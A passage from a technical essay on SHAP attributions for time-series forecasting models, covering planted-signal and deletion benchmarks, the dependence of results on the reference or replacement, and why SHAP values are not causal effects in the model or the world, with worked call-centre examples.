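| Lag 1 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 0 |
| Lag 2 | 1.2 | 5.76 | 0 |

If 840 calls arrive, the forecast is perfect, and the two lags together are credited with removing the baseline's squared error of 23.04. If 600 arrive, the forecast is 240 calls too high and the baseline 240 too low. Each lag then reduces the error if it is added first and increases it by the same amount if it is added second, so both attributions are zero even though the model used both lags to make the forecast.

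### Planting a signal

Zhao and colleagues generated windows of 24 time steps and 8 variables. The target depended on one variable at four consecutive steps and on another at four later steps. They trained an LSTM on 12,000 of these windows and calculated the centre of each variable's lag profile, weighting each step by its mean absolute attribution.

The steps run from 0 (oldest) to 23 (newest), so the planted centres were 9.5 and 17.5, or lags of 14.5 and 6.5 counting back from the forecast. TempShap estimated them at 9.7 and 17.0 and ranked the two variables above the other six.

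Both errors are in the direction of the middle of the window, at 11.5. An even spread of 8% to 10% of the absolute attribution over all the steps would explain both. Sampling error and small weights on irrelevant steps could together produce that much.

The players, meaning the units that receive attributions, also have to be small enough for the question. In a similar test with centres at 9 and 17, TempShap estimated them at 9.4 and 16.4, while GroupSegment-SHAP, which combines related variables into one player, gave 13.0 and 11.5.

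This was an easy case in one respect, because the values at different time steps were independent and only the planted steps held any information about the target. In an autocorrelated series, a network could forecast from the neighbouring steps instead, and an attribution profile centred on those steps could be correct.

A planted signal tests what the network has learned as well as the explanation. Baer (2026) describes *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating such tests, and states the usual assumption that if the planted feature is the only thing that distinguishes the classes and the network is accurate, the network probably relies on that feature. The assumption fails if the data contain an unintended shortcut.

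An analyst can easily create a shortcut by accident. Suppose each series consists of noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a raised stretch that covers 40% of the window and has a height of 1 in one class and 2 in the other. If the analyst then standardises each series, the noise outside the raised stretch has a standard deviation of about 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second, because the taller stretch adds more variance. A network could classify the series from this noise alone. An attribution that highlighted the noise would then be right about the network but fail the test.

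### The 2020 benchmark and what followed

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, planted signals on a much larger scale. Their windows had 50 variables at 50 time steps. In most datasets, they added 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other. They used ten arrangements of the informative cells and seven kinds of background series. They trained two types of LSTM, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. The main results cover only models with more than 95% accuracy.

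The explanation methods included DeepSHAP, Shapley value sampling and Gradient SHAP, a relative of expected gradients. Most combinations of network and method did poorly, and many were little better than a random ranking. The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every variable at those steps as important. The type of network affected the scores more than the method did.

Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the time steps first, then the variables within the important steps, and multiplying the two scores. For the convolutional network with a block in the middle of the window, this raised the combined precision and recall score of plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399. DeepSHAP without this two-step method scored 0.344.

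Precision is the share of highlighted cells that belong to the planted block, and recall is the share of the block that the method highlights. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, object that a good network may need only a fraction of the block, in which case a faithful explanation gets low recall. Ismail and colleagues had already noted that a network may not need the whole block, and added a deletion test partly for that reason.

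Exact SHAP values would not give perfect recall even for a network that uses the whole block. Each planted cell in the positive class equals 1 plus noise, while the background mean is 0. In a linear classifier with equal weights on the block and standard Gaussian noise, about one planted cell in eight would have an attribution less than a quarter of the average size, because the noise nearly cancels the signal there.

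Later work confirmed how much the scores depend on the network. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) used a different training procedure on the same benchmark, and the scores of several explanation methods improved even though the methods had not changed. Low scores on the original networks were therefore partly due to how those networks were trained.

A newer approach derives the reference answer from the network instead of the data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, started with computer-generated pictures of birds and turned each outline into a time series of distances from the bird's centre. To find a wing's importance, they removed it from the picture, recalculated the series and measured the change in the classifier's output. The original bird dataset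 includes training pictures with missing parts, so a bird without a wing differs less from the training data. Their time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, but this doesn't invalidate the test, because the reference answer describes what the classifier does, including its mistakes.

The test still isn't neutral for SHAP, because removing one part at a time gives different answers from a Shapley value when parts interact. If a classifier recognises a bird from either its beak or its tail, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the reference answer is zero for both. The Shapley value gives each half the credit, so SHAP would score lower on the test.

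### Models with known attributions

Zhao and colleagues used the exact formula for linear models to check their software on DLinear, a linear forecaster they trained on weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data. For this test, they changed the payoff from squared error to the forecast itself. TempShap's estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values on all three datasets and ranked the cells in the same order. An alternative estimator that uses only selected groups of cells had correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

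A single joining order gives the exact answer for a linear model, so correct code was bound to pass. The test is good at catching misaligned lags, reversed signs and scaling errors, but it can't measure how well an estimator handles interactions.

With squared error as the payoff, even a linear forecaster has interactions between pairs of cells. Zhao and colleagues proved that one joining order and its reverse are still enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. Across the two orders, each cell in a pair joins before the other exactly once, so the two cells split their interaction equally.

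For a nonlinear network, an attribution can be checked against exact Shapley values if the game is small enough to solve completely. In one test, the window had 6 time steps and 2 variables, which gives 12 cells and 4,096 coalitions. The planted centre was 2.5, and the centre computed from the exact Shapley values was 2.54. TempShap's estimate was also 2.54, so the gap of 0.04 came from the network or from the use of absolute values, not from the estimator.

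An analyst can run the same kind of check on a long window by dividing it into 12 segments and treating each one as a player. With 100 reference sequences, the exact calculation takes 409,600 network runs per window. KernelSHAP should give nearly the same 12 attributions using only a few hundred of the 4,096 coalitions. Agreement between the two does not test whether the references were a sensible choice.

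### Redundant inputs and changes of reference

Zhao and colleagues also used TempShap in the earlier test on two noisy copies of one signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.80, the LSTM's accuracy losses from removing each copy alone added up to 42% of its loss from removing both, while TempShap's attributions added up to 109% of that combined loss.

A correct Shapley method need not give the pair 100% of the loss. The Shapley rule fixes the total for all players, but it doesn't require a group's share to equal the loss from removing that group. When the researchers made each whole variable a player and solved the game exactly, the pair received 347% of the loss on average. The test is therefore only weak evidence that TempShap gives the pair the right amount.

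They also tested how much the lag profiles depend on the reference. Replacing the training mean with an average over sampled values, the usual interventional calculation, moved the centre of the profile by a median of 0.3 lags and at most 1.4 across nine combinations of dataset and network. A conditional reference moved it by about one lag or less in eight cases and by three lags in the ninth, an LSTM trained on exchange rates.

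The centre can stay stable while individual cells change greatly. A profile with its weight split evenly between steps 11 and 13 has the same centre as one split evenly between steps 1 and 23. Most of the profiles from real data were also nearly flat, and a flat profile over 24 steps has its centre at 11.5 no matter how the attributions vary from window to window.

The sampling tests show that the centre is insensitive to errors in the attributions. With just one joining order and its reverse, the attributions for the weather LSTM had a typical error of 22%, but the centre was off by only 0.18 lags. Anyone making a claim about a particular lag should therefore compare that lag's attribution directly under each reference.

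### Deletion tests need a reference of their own

A deletion test replaces inputs one step at a time, from highest to lowest attribution, and records the model's performance after each step. If the ranking is good, performance should fall quickly. The test works on any dataset, but it requires choosing values to replace the deleted inputs, just as SHAP requires choosing values for absent inputs.

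In a linear model, an input's SHAP attribution equals the change in output from replacing that input with its background mean. If a deletion test uses the same mean as the explanation, no ranking can produce a larger change at the first step than ranking inputs by the size of their SHAP attributions. For the call-centre window (10, 8), replacing lag 1 changes the forecast most when the test uses the quiet mean. But lag 1 has an attribution of zero against the busy background, so a ranking from that explanation would delete lag 2 first and do badly on the test, even though the explanation is correct for the busy period.

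*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence in image classifiers. It scored more than 15 explanation methods with deletion tests on over 2,000 images, and the order of the methods changed with the replacement. It also showed that the best ranking of a linear model's inputs depends on the replacement. Suppose the call-centre window is (4, 10). Replacing a lag with zero changes the forecast by 2.4 for lag 1 and 3.0 for lag 2, so lag 2 ranks first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by an average of 0.3 for lag 1 and 0.15 for lag 2, so lag 1 ranks first.

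None of the standard replacements tested solved the problem. The ones that removed information well produced images unlike the training data, while the more realistic ones left information behind. For example, if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it, a program that fills in the deleted background may put the snow back. In a time series, conditional replacement can likewise reconstruct a deleted busy hour from the busy hours on either side.

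Šimić and colleagues compared 23 replacement methods on five types of time-series classifier and found that here, too, the choice strongly affected which explanations appeared faithful. In their early experiments, some replacements made a predicted probability drop from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed inputs were important. Papadeas and colleagues' scores for zero and average backgrounds also depended on the replacement in some cases.

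Šimić and colleagues recommend using several replacements and running each test in both directions. If deleting the lowest-ranked inputs first lowers performance almost as quickly as deleting the highest-ranked first, the replacement is probably causing the drop.

Repeating the test with new random references is a much weaker check. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) explained a network's forecasts for 30 grocery sales series and repeated the deletion test with five background draws. The attribution ranking beat a random order with every draw, by an average of 0.22 to 0.26. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to a chance background draw, but it could still change under a different replacement rule, and a random order is easy to beat.

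### The reversal in TempShap's results

Zhao and colleagues ran deletion tests on three datasets with three types of network, training each combination three times. For each of the 27 runs, they ranked the cells using 24 windows and tested the ranking on 24 others. They compared TempShap with leave-one-out, which replaces one cell at a time in an otherwise complete window, and with PAX-TS, which measures how forecasts respond to local changes in the input.

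They then repeated the tests with conditional replacements, keeping the rankings and windows the same.

| TempShap ranking | Mean replacement | Conditional replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed, against leave-one-out | Won 26 of 27 | Won 11 of 27 |
| Signed, against PAX-TS | Won 24 of 27 | Won 3 of 27 |
| Absolute, against leave-one-out | Won 16 of 27 | Won 21 of 27 |

The 11 wins against leave-one-out are close to what chance would give, so the advantage disappeared, but leave-one-out was not clearly better. Against PAX-TS, the result did reverse. With conditional replacement, ranking TempShap's attributions by absolute size gave the best median score.

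The signed ranking had an advantage in the original test because both used the same replacement and the same measure of performance, squared error. Under this ranking, the test first deleted the cells that reduced error and left those that increased it until last, so some half-deleted windows gave worse forecasts than windows with every cell set to its mean.

Zhao and colleagues do not establish what caused the reversal. Poor conditional replacements may have caused it, and on the electricity-transformer data some replacements were less accurate than the training mean. But even with that dataset excluded, the signed ranking outperformed leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

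Correlation between inputs may be part of the reason. Suppose a model's forecast is lag 1 plus 0.8 times the temperature, and the model ignores lag 2. Lag 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with lag 1, and temperature is unrelated to both lags. Each input has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a value of 2 in the window.

| Input deleted first | Change with mean replacement | Change with conditional replacement |
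| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Temperature | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Mean replacement makes lag 1 the most important input. Conditional replacement reconstructs most of lag 1 from lag 2, so deleting lag 1 has little effect and temperature ranks first. The first result shows which inputs the model uses and the second shows which information is hard to replace, so a ranking made for one purpose can easily fail a test of the other.

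Retraining also changes what a deletion test measures. *TimeSliver* (2026) ranks the time points, trains new models on only the points that remain unmasked, and averages the accuracy of four architectures. This avoids testing a model on a mixture of real and replaced values that it wasn't trained on. But the new models can learn to use lag 2 when lag 1 is missing, so their accuracy shows which time points contain useful information, whether or not the original network used it. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* has a similar limitation, because it scores explanations by their effect on a committee of other classifiers.

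### When the tests disagree

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) applied planted-signal and deletion tests to the same explanations. They made eight datasets in which the two classes differed in the height or length of a planted feature. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and a method that masks parts of the input, but not SHAP.

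The planted-signal scores were better for the class with the larger feature in seven datasets, while the deletion scores were better for the other class in six. Across individual series, the average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class, so a good score on one test barely predicted a good score on the other.

The choice of replacement could greatly affect the score here too. For integrated gradients on one network, switching the replacement from random noise to zeros raised the deletion score from 0.33 to 0.72 for series with a steep trend, but lowered it from 0.18 to −0.01 for series with a gentler one.

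The disagreement doesn't show which test was wrong. A network may detect a raised stretch from its edges alone, and a faithful explanation would then cover little of the planted feature. Baer and colleagues suggest this may happen in the datasets with level shifts.

Agreement between retrained networks cannot replace these tests. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 explanation methods using 90 networks trained on heart recordings, ten for each of nine diagnoses. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave the most consistent explanations across retrained networks, with a correlation of 0.82. But when the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, SmoothGrad's explanations still partly resembled the originals, so some of its consistency must have come from the recordings or the network's structure.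 The explanations from the two SHAP methods, DeepLiftSHAP and GradientSHAP, lost almost all resemblance to the originals, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned.

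## Is a SHAP value a causal account of how the model behaves?

SHAP changes a trained network's inputs, runs the network again, and averages the results of many such experiments. There is therefore a good case for calling its values causal, but the average can be far from the effect of changing one input. A large attribution for lag 1, for example, doesn't guarantee that a different value at lag 1 would have changed the forecast a lot, although people often read it that way. Anyone can check by changing that value and running the network again.

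### Setting the inputs by hand

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, made the case by separating two things that normally have the same value. One is the real feature, such as the number of calls that came in last hour. The other is the number that the program reads. An analyst can type a different number into the program without changing how many people called. The argument then runs as follows:

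1. The program's output depends only on the numbers it reads, so its inputs cause its output. This is true whatever the causal relations among the real features.
2. To find the worth of a coalition $S$, SHAP sets the inputs in $S$ to their observed values. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality, this intervention is $do(X_S = x_S)$.
3. Typing in a value for lag 1 does not change what the program reads at lag 2. The inputs outside $S$ therefore keep their usual joint distribution, which gives

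$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the interventional value function.

The conditional value function gives the model's expected output when an input is observed rather than set. Observing a busy hour at lag 1 makes a busy hour at lag 2 more likely, so the expected output changes partly because of lag 2. Conditional attributions can therefore be nonzero for an input that the model ignores.

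Janzing and colleagues therefore argue that the interventional function, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is the right quantity. They also compared the two functions on linear models, where the interventional values came closer to each feature's coefficient times its deviation from the mean. This result adds little to their much stronger argument, because that formula is itself the interventional value for a linear model.

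It also gives a SHAP value a precise causal meaning. Suppose we start with a random reference sequence and switch its inputs to their observed values one at a time, in random order. The SHAP value of lag 1 is the average change in output when we switch lag 1.

Two of the three researchers later qualified the argument. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still treat setting an input as the right way to fix its value, but object to running the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. They cite work by other researchers on models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs. Those researchers removed the feature's attribution by changing how the models treated unrealistic inputs.

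Their solution, ManifoldShap, averages only over composites in a region of realistic data, which brings back some of the influence of correlations. Suppose a model returns the first of two binary inputs that are always equal in the data. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are then realistic, so at (1, 1) ManifoldShap gives half the credit to the second input, even though the model ignores it.

### One number for many interventions

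Suppose a model flags sudden changes in call volume. Its inputs are two hours, each coded 1 if busy and 0 if quiet, and it returns 1 if exactly one of them was busy (the exclusive-or function). The window is (1, 1), the reference is (0, 0), and the model returns 0 for both.

The output rises from 0 to 1 if lag 1 switches first and falls from 1 to 0 if it switches second. These changes average to 0, so lag 1 has a SHAP value of 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for lag 2. Yet changing either of the window's inputs alone moves the output from 0 to 1.

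A background that is half (0, 0) and half (1, 1) also produces zeros, and such a background is plausible where neighbouring hours tend to be alike. If the background has equal numbers of all four combinations, each lag gets −0.25, which is still much smaller in magnitude than the effect of changing that lag.

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) define the model intervention effect, which is the quantity many readers have in mind. It is the prediction with an input set to 1 minus the prediction with it set to 0, while the other inputs keep their observed values. For the window (1, 1), it is −1 for each lag. Cheng and colleagues stress that this is an effect on the prediction and does not by itself show an effect in the world.

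SHAP's average includes the effect of changing one lag while the others keep their observed values, but this effect has little weight in a long window. With $d$ players, the coalition that contains all the others has a weight of $1/d$, so in a window of 100 lags, the effect of changing only lag 1 has 1% of the weight. On average across all coalitions, about half of the other lags hold reference values.

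Averaging can also give a nonzero SHAP value to an input that makes no difference to the prediction being explained. Suppose a model returns 0 for (0, 1) and 1 for every other pair of binary inputs, where the first entry is lag 1 and the second is lag 2. For the window (1, 1), the output is 1 whatever the value at lag 2, because the value at lag 1 is 1. With all four combinations as the background, lag 2 still gets −0.125, because it changes the output when lag 1 is 0.

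*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant inputs and zero for relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one in Boolean functions with any number of variables. In the second paper, an input is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that explains the prediction without unnecessary conditions. This definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know what determined a particular prediction, but SHAP measures something different because it also counts an input's effect when other inputs have different values.

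### Saturated inputs

In the overflow example, the call centre's main team takes at most 700 calls an hour. A model of how many it will take, in hundreds, could be

$$y = \min(7,\; 0.6\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2)$$

The output is 7 for the window (10, 8) and 3.6 for the reference (4, 4). The table compares the attributions with the effects of changing one lag at a time.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
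| SHAP attribution | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Change in output if this lag alone returns to 4 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Change in output if this lag alone rises by 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lag 1 has 82% of the total attribution, but another 100 calls in the last hour would not change the output, because the main team is already at its limit. Lag 2 has an attribution of 0.6 even though returning it to its reference value does not change the output. This attribution comes from the case where lag 1 is still at 4.

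Raising a feature that has a positive attribution can even lower the model's output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a score $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ with a standard normal background distribution. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, compared with an average of 0, so the attribution is 2. The score peaks at $x = 1$, so if this person reasonably took the positive attribution as a reason to raise $x$ to 2, their score would fall to 1.

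### How to split an interaction

Kumar and colleagues also question the linearity property, on which the Shapley value's uniqueness depends. They argue that the sum of two games has little meaning when the aim is to explain a model. Without linearity, other divisions of credit are possible, including an equal split among all the inputs the model uses.

Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies $d$ independent inputs that each have a mean of zero, Shapley values give every input an equal share, $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. An equal split would be a poor explanation of a linear model, because it would ignore the coefficients.

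For example, the product of 4 and 0.5 is 2, and each input gets an attribution of 1. Raising the first input by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the output, and raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.4. The attributions are equal even though the output is eight times as sensitive to the second input.

The equal split is defensible if the purpose is to assign credit, because replacing either input with its mean makes the output zero. It is misleading only when used to decide which input to change.

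### What attributions can hide about nearby inputs

The examples so far may not be representative. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result for methods that are both complete (another term for efficient) and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Interventional SHAP has both properties. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.

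In their setting, a user sees the attributions and has to decide how the output responds when one input moves a limited distance from its observed value. The user might want to know whether the output rises or falls. The theorem says that no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every rising model, there is a falling model for which it is right at most 20% of the time. This depends on two assumptions:

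- The input is continuous, and some background values lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions that have either behaviour inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Networks with ReLU activations can represent such functions.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. The table gives the outputs of two models that depend only on lag 1 and are linear between the points listed.

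| Lag 1 | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (reference) | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 (observed) | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 6 | 4 |

Lag 1 has an attribution of 5 − 2 = 3 in both models, but a busier hour would raise the output of model A and lower that of model B. The attribution can also change while a model's behaviour between 9 and 11 stays the same. For example, if model A returned 0 at the reference instead of 2, the attribution would rise to 5.

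The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead for the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, using ten networks per dataset, none of them sequence models. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

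Part of the failure occurs because the test predicts direction by assuming that a higher attribution means raising the feature raises the output. This assumption is wrong even for the linear forecaster. Against the quiet background, a last hour of 3 has an attribution of 0.6 × (3 − 4) = −0.6, although raising that value would raise the forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that published applications use attributions this way, so the result is a fair warning about practice. This explanation does not apply to the sensitivity test, which used only the size of the attribution.

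Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* how far one explanation narrows down what the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that fit it is less flexible than the set that fit the prediction alone. They measure flexibility by how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

For data whose distribution has a density, exact interventional SHAP values are provably not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the given SHAP values and still fit any labels on a sample of other points. The values are informative if the depth is limited, the density is positive everywhere, and the measure of flexibility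 uses enough data points.

Günther and colleagues also draw conclusions about deep networks, but their proofs for SHAP cover trees and other piecewise constant functions. Their standard is so demanding that SHAP fails it even for sums of one-input functions built from deep trees. These models have no interactions to divide among the inputs, and each attribution is exactly the input's own function minus that function's average. An explanation can therefore be correct for one window and reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere.

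### A correct answer to a narrower question

The contrastive reading that Merrick and Taly propose answers many of these objections. In the exclusive-or case, both outputs are 0, so there is no difference to explain. The outputs of models A and B each differ by 3 between the reference and the observed value, so the attribution is correct for both.

Janzing and colleagues similarly defend SHAP against the complaint that it treats equal inputs unequally. Suppose a model adds two inputs, both equal to 2, whose background means are 1.9 and 1.1. Their attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats them identically. The second input is further from its mean, so it contributes more to the output's distance from the baseline.

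The defence works, but it has limits. A contrast fixes only the total of the attributions, and the split depends on the Shapley rule when inputs interact. In the exclusive-or case, switching lag 1 always changes the output by +1 or −1, never by 0. Kumar and colleagues describe the question behind SHAP as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and note that there may be no case with the expected output, which is the baseline. For instance, the alarm model returns only 0 or 1, but its baseline is 0.5 when the background contains all four combinations.

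Users may read more into SHAP values than the values support. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Analysts who report SHAP values should therefore state the contrast those values describe, and use a different method if the reader wants to know what would happen after a change.

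### Same attributions, different networks

Even a complete account of how the output depends on the inputs would not show how the network computes that output. Exact Shapley values depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, not on how the hidden layers implement it, a property called implementation invariance.

For example, one network could compute the call-centre forecast directly as $0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2$. Another could first compute the average of the two hours and the change between them, and then combine these:

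$$f = 0.9 \cdot \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 0.15\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

For the window (10, 8), this gives 8.1 + 0.3 = 8.4, the same as before, and the two formulas agree for every other window. The two networks therefore have the same attributions, so we can't tell from the attributions that the second network has a unit for the trend.

SHAP values also do not show how a model stores past inputs. A large attribution at lag 24 shows that the value at that lag affects some of the outputs that SHAP averages, but not whether an LSTM stored the value for a day or merged it into a running average. DeepSHAP does not solve this problem. If it gives different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, the difference is approximation error and not a reliable description of their hidden layers.

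### Testing the model directly

The analyst can find out how a forecast responds to lag 1 by varying lag 1 and holding the other inputs fixed. The resulting curve contains more information than a single attribution. For the model of the main team's calls, with lag 2 at 8, the output rises from 6 to 7 as lag 1 goes from 6 to about 7.7, and then stays flat. The curve shows that a quiet last hour would have lowered the forecast, while a busier one would not have changed it.

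The new values should be plausible given the rest of the window. If hourly counts are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 200 calls, and neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.9, the last hour is usually within about 170 calls of the value predicted from the hour before. Testing values far outside that range would give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, as splicing does. If the inputs also include a 24-hour total, that total must change with the hourly count.

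Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input, as long as the derivative exists. It can miss the effects of larger changes. In the model of the main team's calls, the gradient for lag 1 is zero at the window (10, 8), although reducing lag 1 to 4 would lower the output by 2.2.

For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times, and they give a guarantee for models whose output has a known maximum rate of change. Suppose that rate is 1 per unit of input. A bump 0.1 high must then be at least 0.2 wide. If the analyst tests random values over a range of 2 units, each run has a 10% chance of landing on the bump, so 22 runs will find it about 90% of the time.

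Testing several inputs together takes far more runs. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models whose output changes by over 1% when the features change by 5%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so an exhaustive test of 100 lags is impossible. But an analyst who suspects that two lags interact can change each alone and then both together. In the exclusive-or case, these three runs show the whole pattern, which the two zeros do not.

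To study the mechanism, the analyst has to change values inside the network. In activation patching, the analyst runs the network on the window and on a reference sequence, copies one internal activation from the reference run into the window run, and measures how the output changes. In the network with separate units for the average and the trend, replacing the average of 9 with the quiet value of 4 lowers the forecast by 4.5, and replacing the trend of 2 with 0 lowers it by 0.3. The other network has no such units, so the analyst cannot make these replacements in it.

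In an LSTM that reads the window from oldest to newest and forecasts from its final state, everything it retains from before lag 10 passes through its state at that point, so replacing the whole state has the same effect as replacing all the older inputs. Replacing one memory unit at a time can show which unit carries the older information. The resulting mixed states may be unlike any the network normally produces, so the analyst should repeat the test with several references. If two units store the same information, replacing either one may change nothing, so the analyst should also try replacing them together.

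## Can a SHAP value show what causes the outcome in the world?

Running a network on altered inputs shows how its forecast responds, but people who use forecasts often want to change the outcome itself. A large attribution doesn't show that changing an input would change the outcome, because a network learns whatever predicts the outcome, and many good predictors have no effect on it. If last hour's advertising has a large attribution in a forecast of calls, a call-centre manager can't conclude from this that less advertising would mean fewer calls.

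### A hidden common cause

Suppose the call centre belongs to an internet provider. An outage brings complaints on social media within minutes and phone calls an hour later. Measured as deviations from their averages, the two series follow

$$x = U + \varepsilon, \qquad y = U$$

where $U$ is the size of the outage, $x$ is the number of complaints, $y$ is the number of calls in the next hour, and $\varepsilon$ is noise from unrelated complaints. $U$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and each has variance 1. The company records $x$ and $y$ but not $U$.

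The best linear forecast of $y$ is $x/2$, because the covariance of $x$ and $y$ is half the variance of $x$. It explains half of the variance in calls, so it's useful. When $x$ is 2, the forecast is 1 and the baseline is 0, so complaints get an attribution of 1. That is correct for the model, but deleting every complaint wouldn't change the number of calls, because $y$ depends only on $U$.

More data would not fix this, because 0.5 is the right coefficient for forecasting. If $U$ and $\varepsilon$ are normally distributed, a different process in which each complaint causes half a call would produce data with the same distribution, so no method can tell the two processes apart from $x$ and $y$ alone.

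The complaints come before the calls, so the calls can't have caused them, but an outage could have caused both. Time order can even mislead when people act on what they expect. If the manager adds staff ahead of busy hours, staffing at lag 1 will predict calls, even though extra staff don't cause people to call.

### Granger causality

Granger causality, a concept from econometrics, has the same limit despite its name. A series $x$ Granger-causes a series $y$ if the past of $x$ improves forecasts of $y$ that already use all other available information, including the past of $y$. If outages are independent from hour to hour, past calls contain no information about the next outage, so complaints Granger-cause calls. Once the company starts recording outages, complaints no longer improve the forecast, so they no longer Granger-cause calls, although nothing about the customers has changed.

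A nonzero SHAP value is weaker evidence than a Granger test. The test compares forecasts made with and without the history of $x$, while SHAP explains a single fitted network, whose output may depend on $x$ even if $x$ doesn't improve its forecasts. An analyst can test for Granger causality with neural networks by training one with the history of $x$ and one without it, then comparing their errors on new data.

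### A chain of causes

An input can also affect the outcome and get no attribution at all. Suppose callers who can't get through ring again an hour later, so that a busy hour makes the next one busier:

$$x_1 = 0.8\,x_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad y = x_1 + \text{noise}$$

Here $x_2$ and $x_1$ are the calls at lags 2 and 1, again as deviations from average, and each has variance 1. The best forecast is $x_1$, because lag 2 adds no information once lag 1 is known. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1, interventional SHAP gives lag 1 an attribution of 1 and lag 2 an attribution of 0.

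Yet one extra unit of calls at lag 2 raises lag 1, and therefore $y$, by 0.8. A manager who took the zero to mean that lag 2 doesn't matter would miss a chance to prevent repeat calls by adding staff earlier. Granger tests can also miss indirect effects. If advertising raises website visits and those visits raise calls, advertising doesn't improve a one-step forecast that already uses the visits.

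The total effects of the two lags are 0.8 and 1, a sum of 1.8, but the forecast is only 1 above its baseline. Attributions that add up to this difference therefore can't both be total effects. The effect of lag 2 passes through lag 1, so adding the two total effects counts the part they share twice.

### Good predictors and bad advice

SHAP's documentation includes a warning about causal readings, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, the first author of the original SHAP paper. They simulated 10,000 customers who could renew a subscription and trained a tree ensemble to predict renewals from eight features. They then compared the model's SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation.

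| Feature | Apparent effect in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who are likely to leave |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None | Spending follows product usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
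| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | The calls lead to other interactions, which get part of the credit |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive | No difference, because the economy is independent of the other causes |

A company that took the first two rows as advice would add bugs to its product and cancel its discounts. The third row is more dangerous because most people would readily believe that advertising helps.

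For advertising, the recorded data are enough to correct the mistake. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which works in three steps:

1. Predict advertising spend from the features that might influence it.
2. Predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the part of spending that the first model missed predicts the part of renewal that the second model missed.

Double machine learning gave no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). It wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because the data did not include how much each customer needed the product and the method could not adjust for it. In the outage example, the method would estimate the effect of complaints as 0 if the company recorded outages and as 0.5 if it did not.

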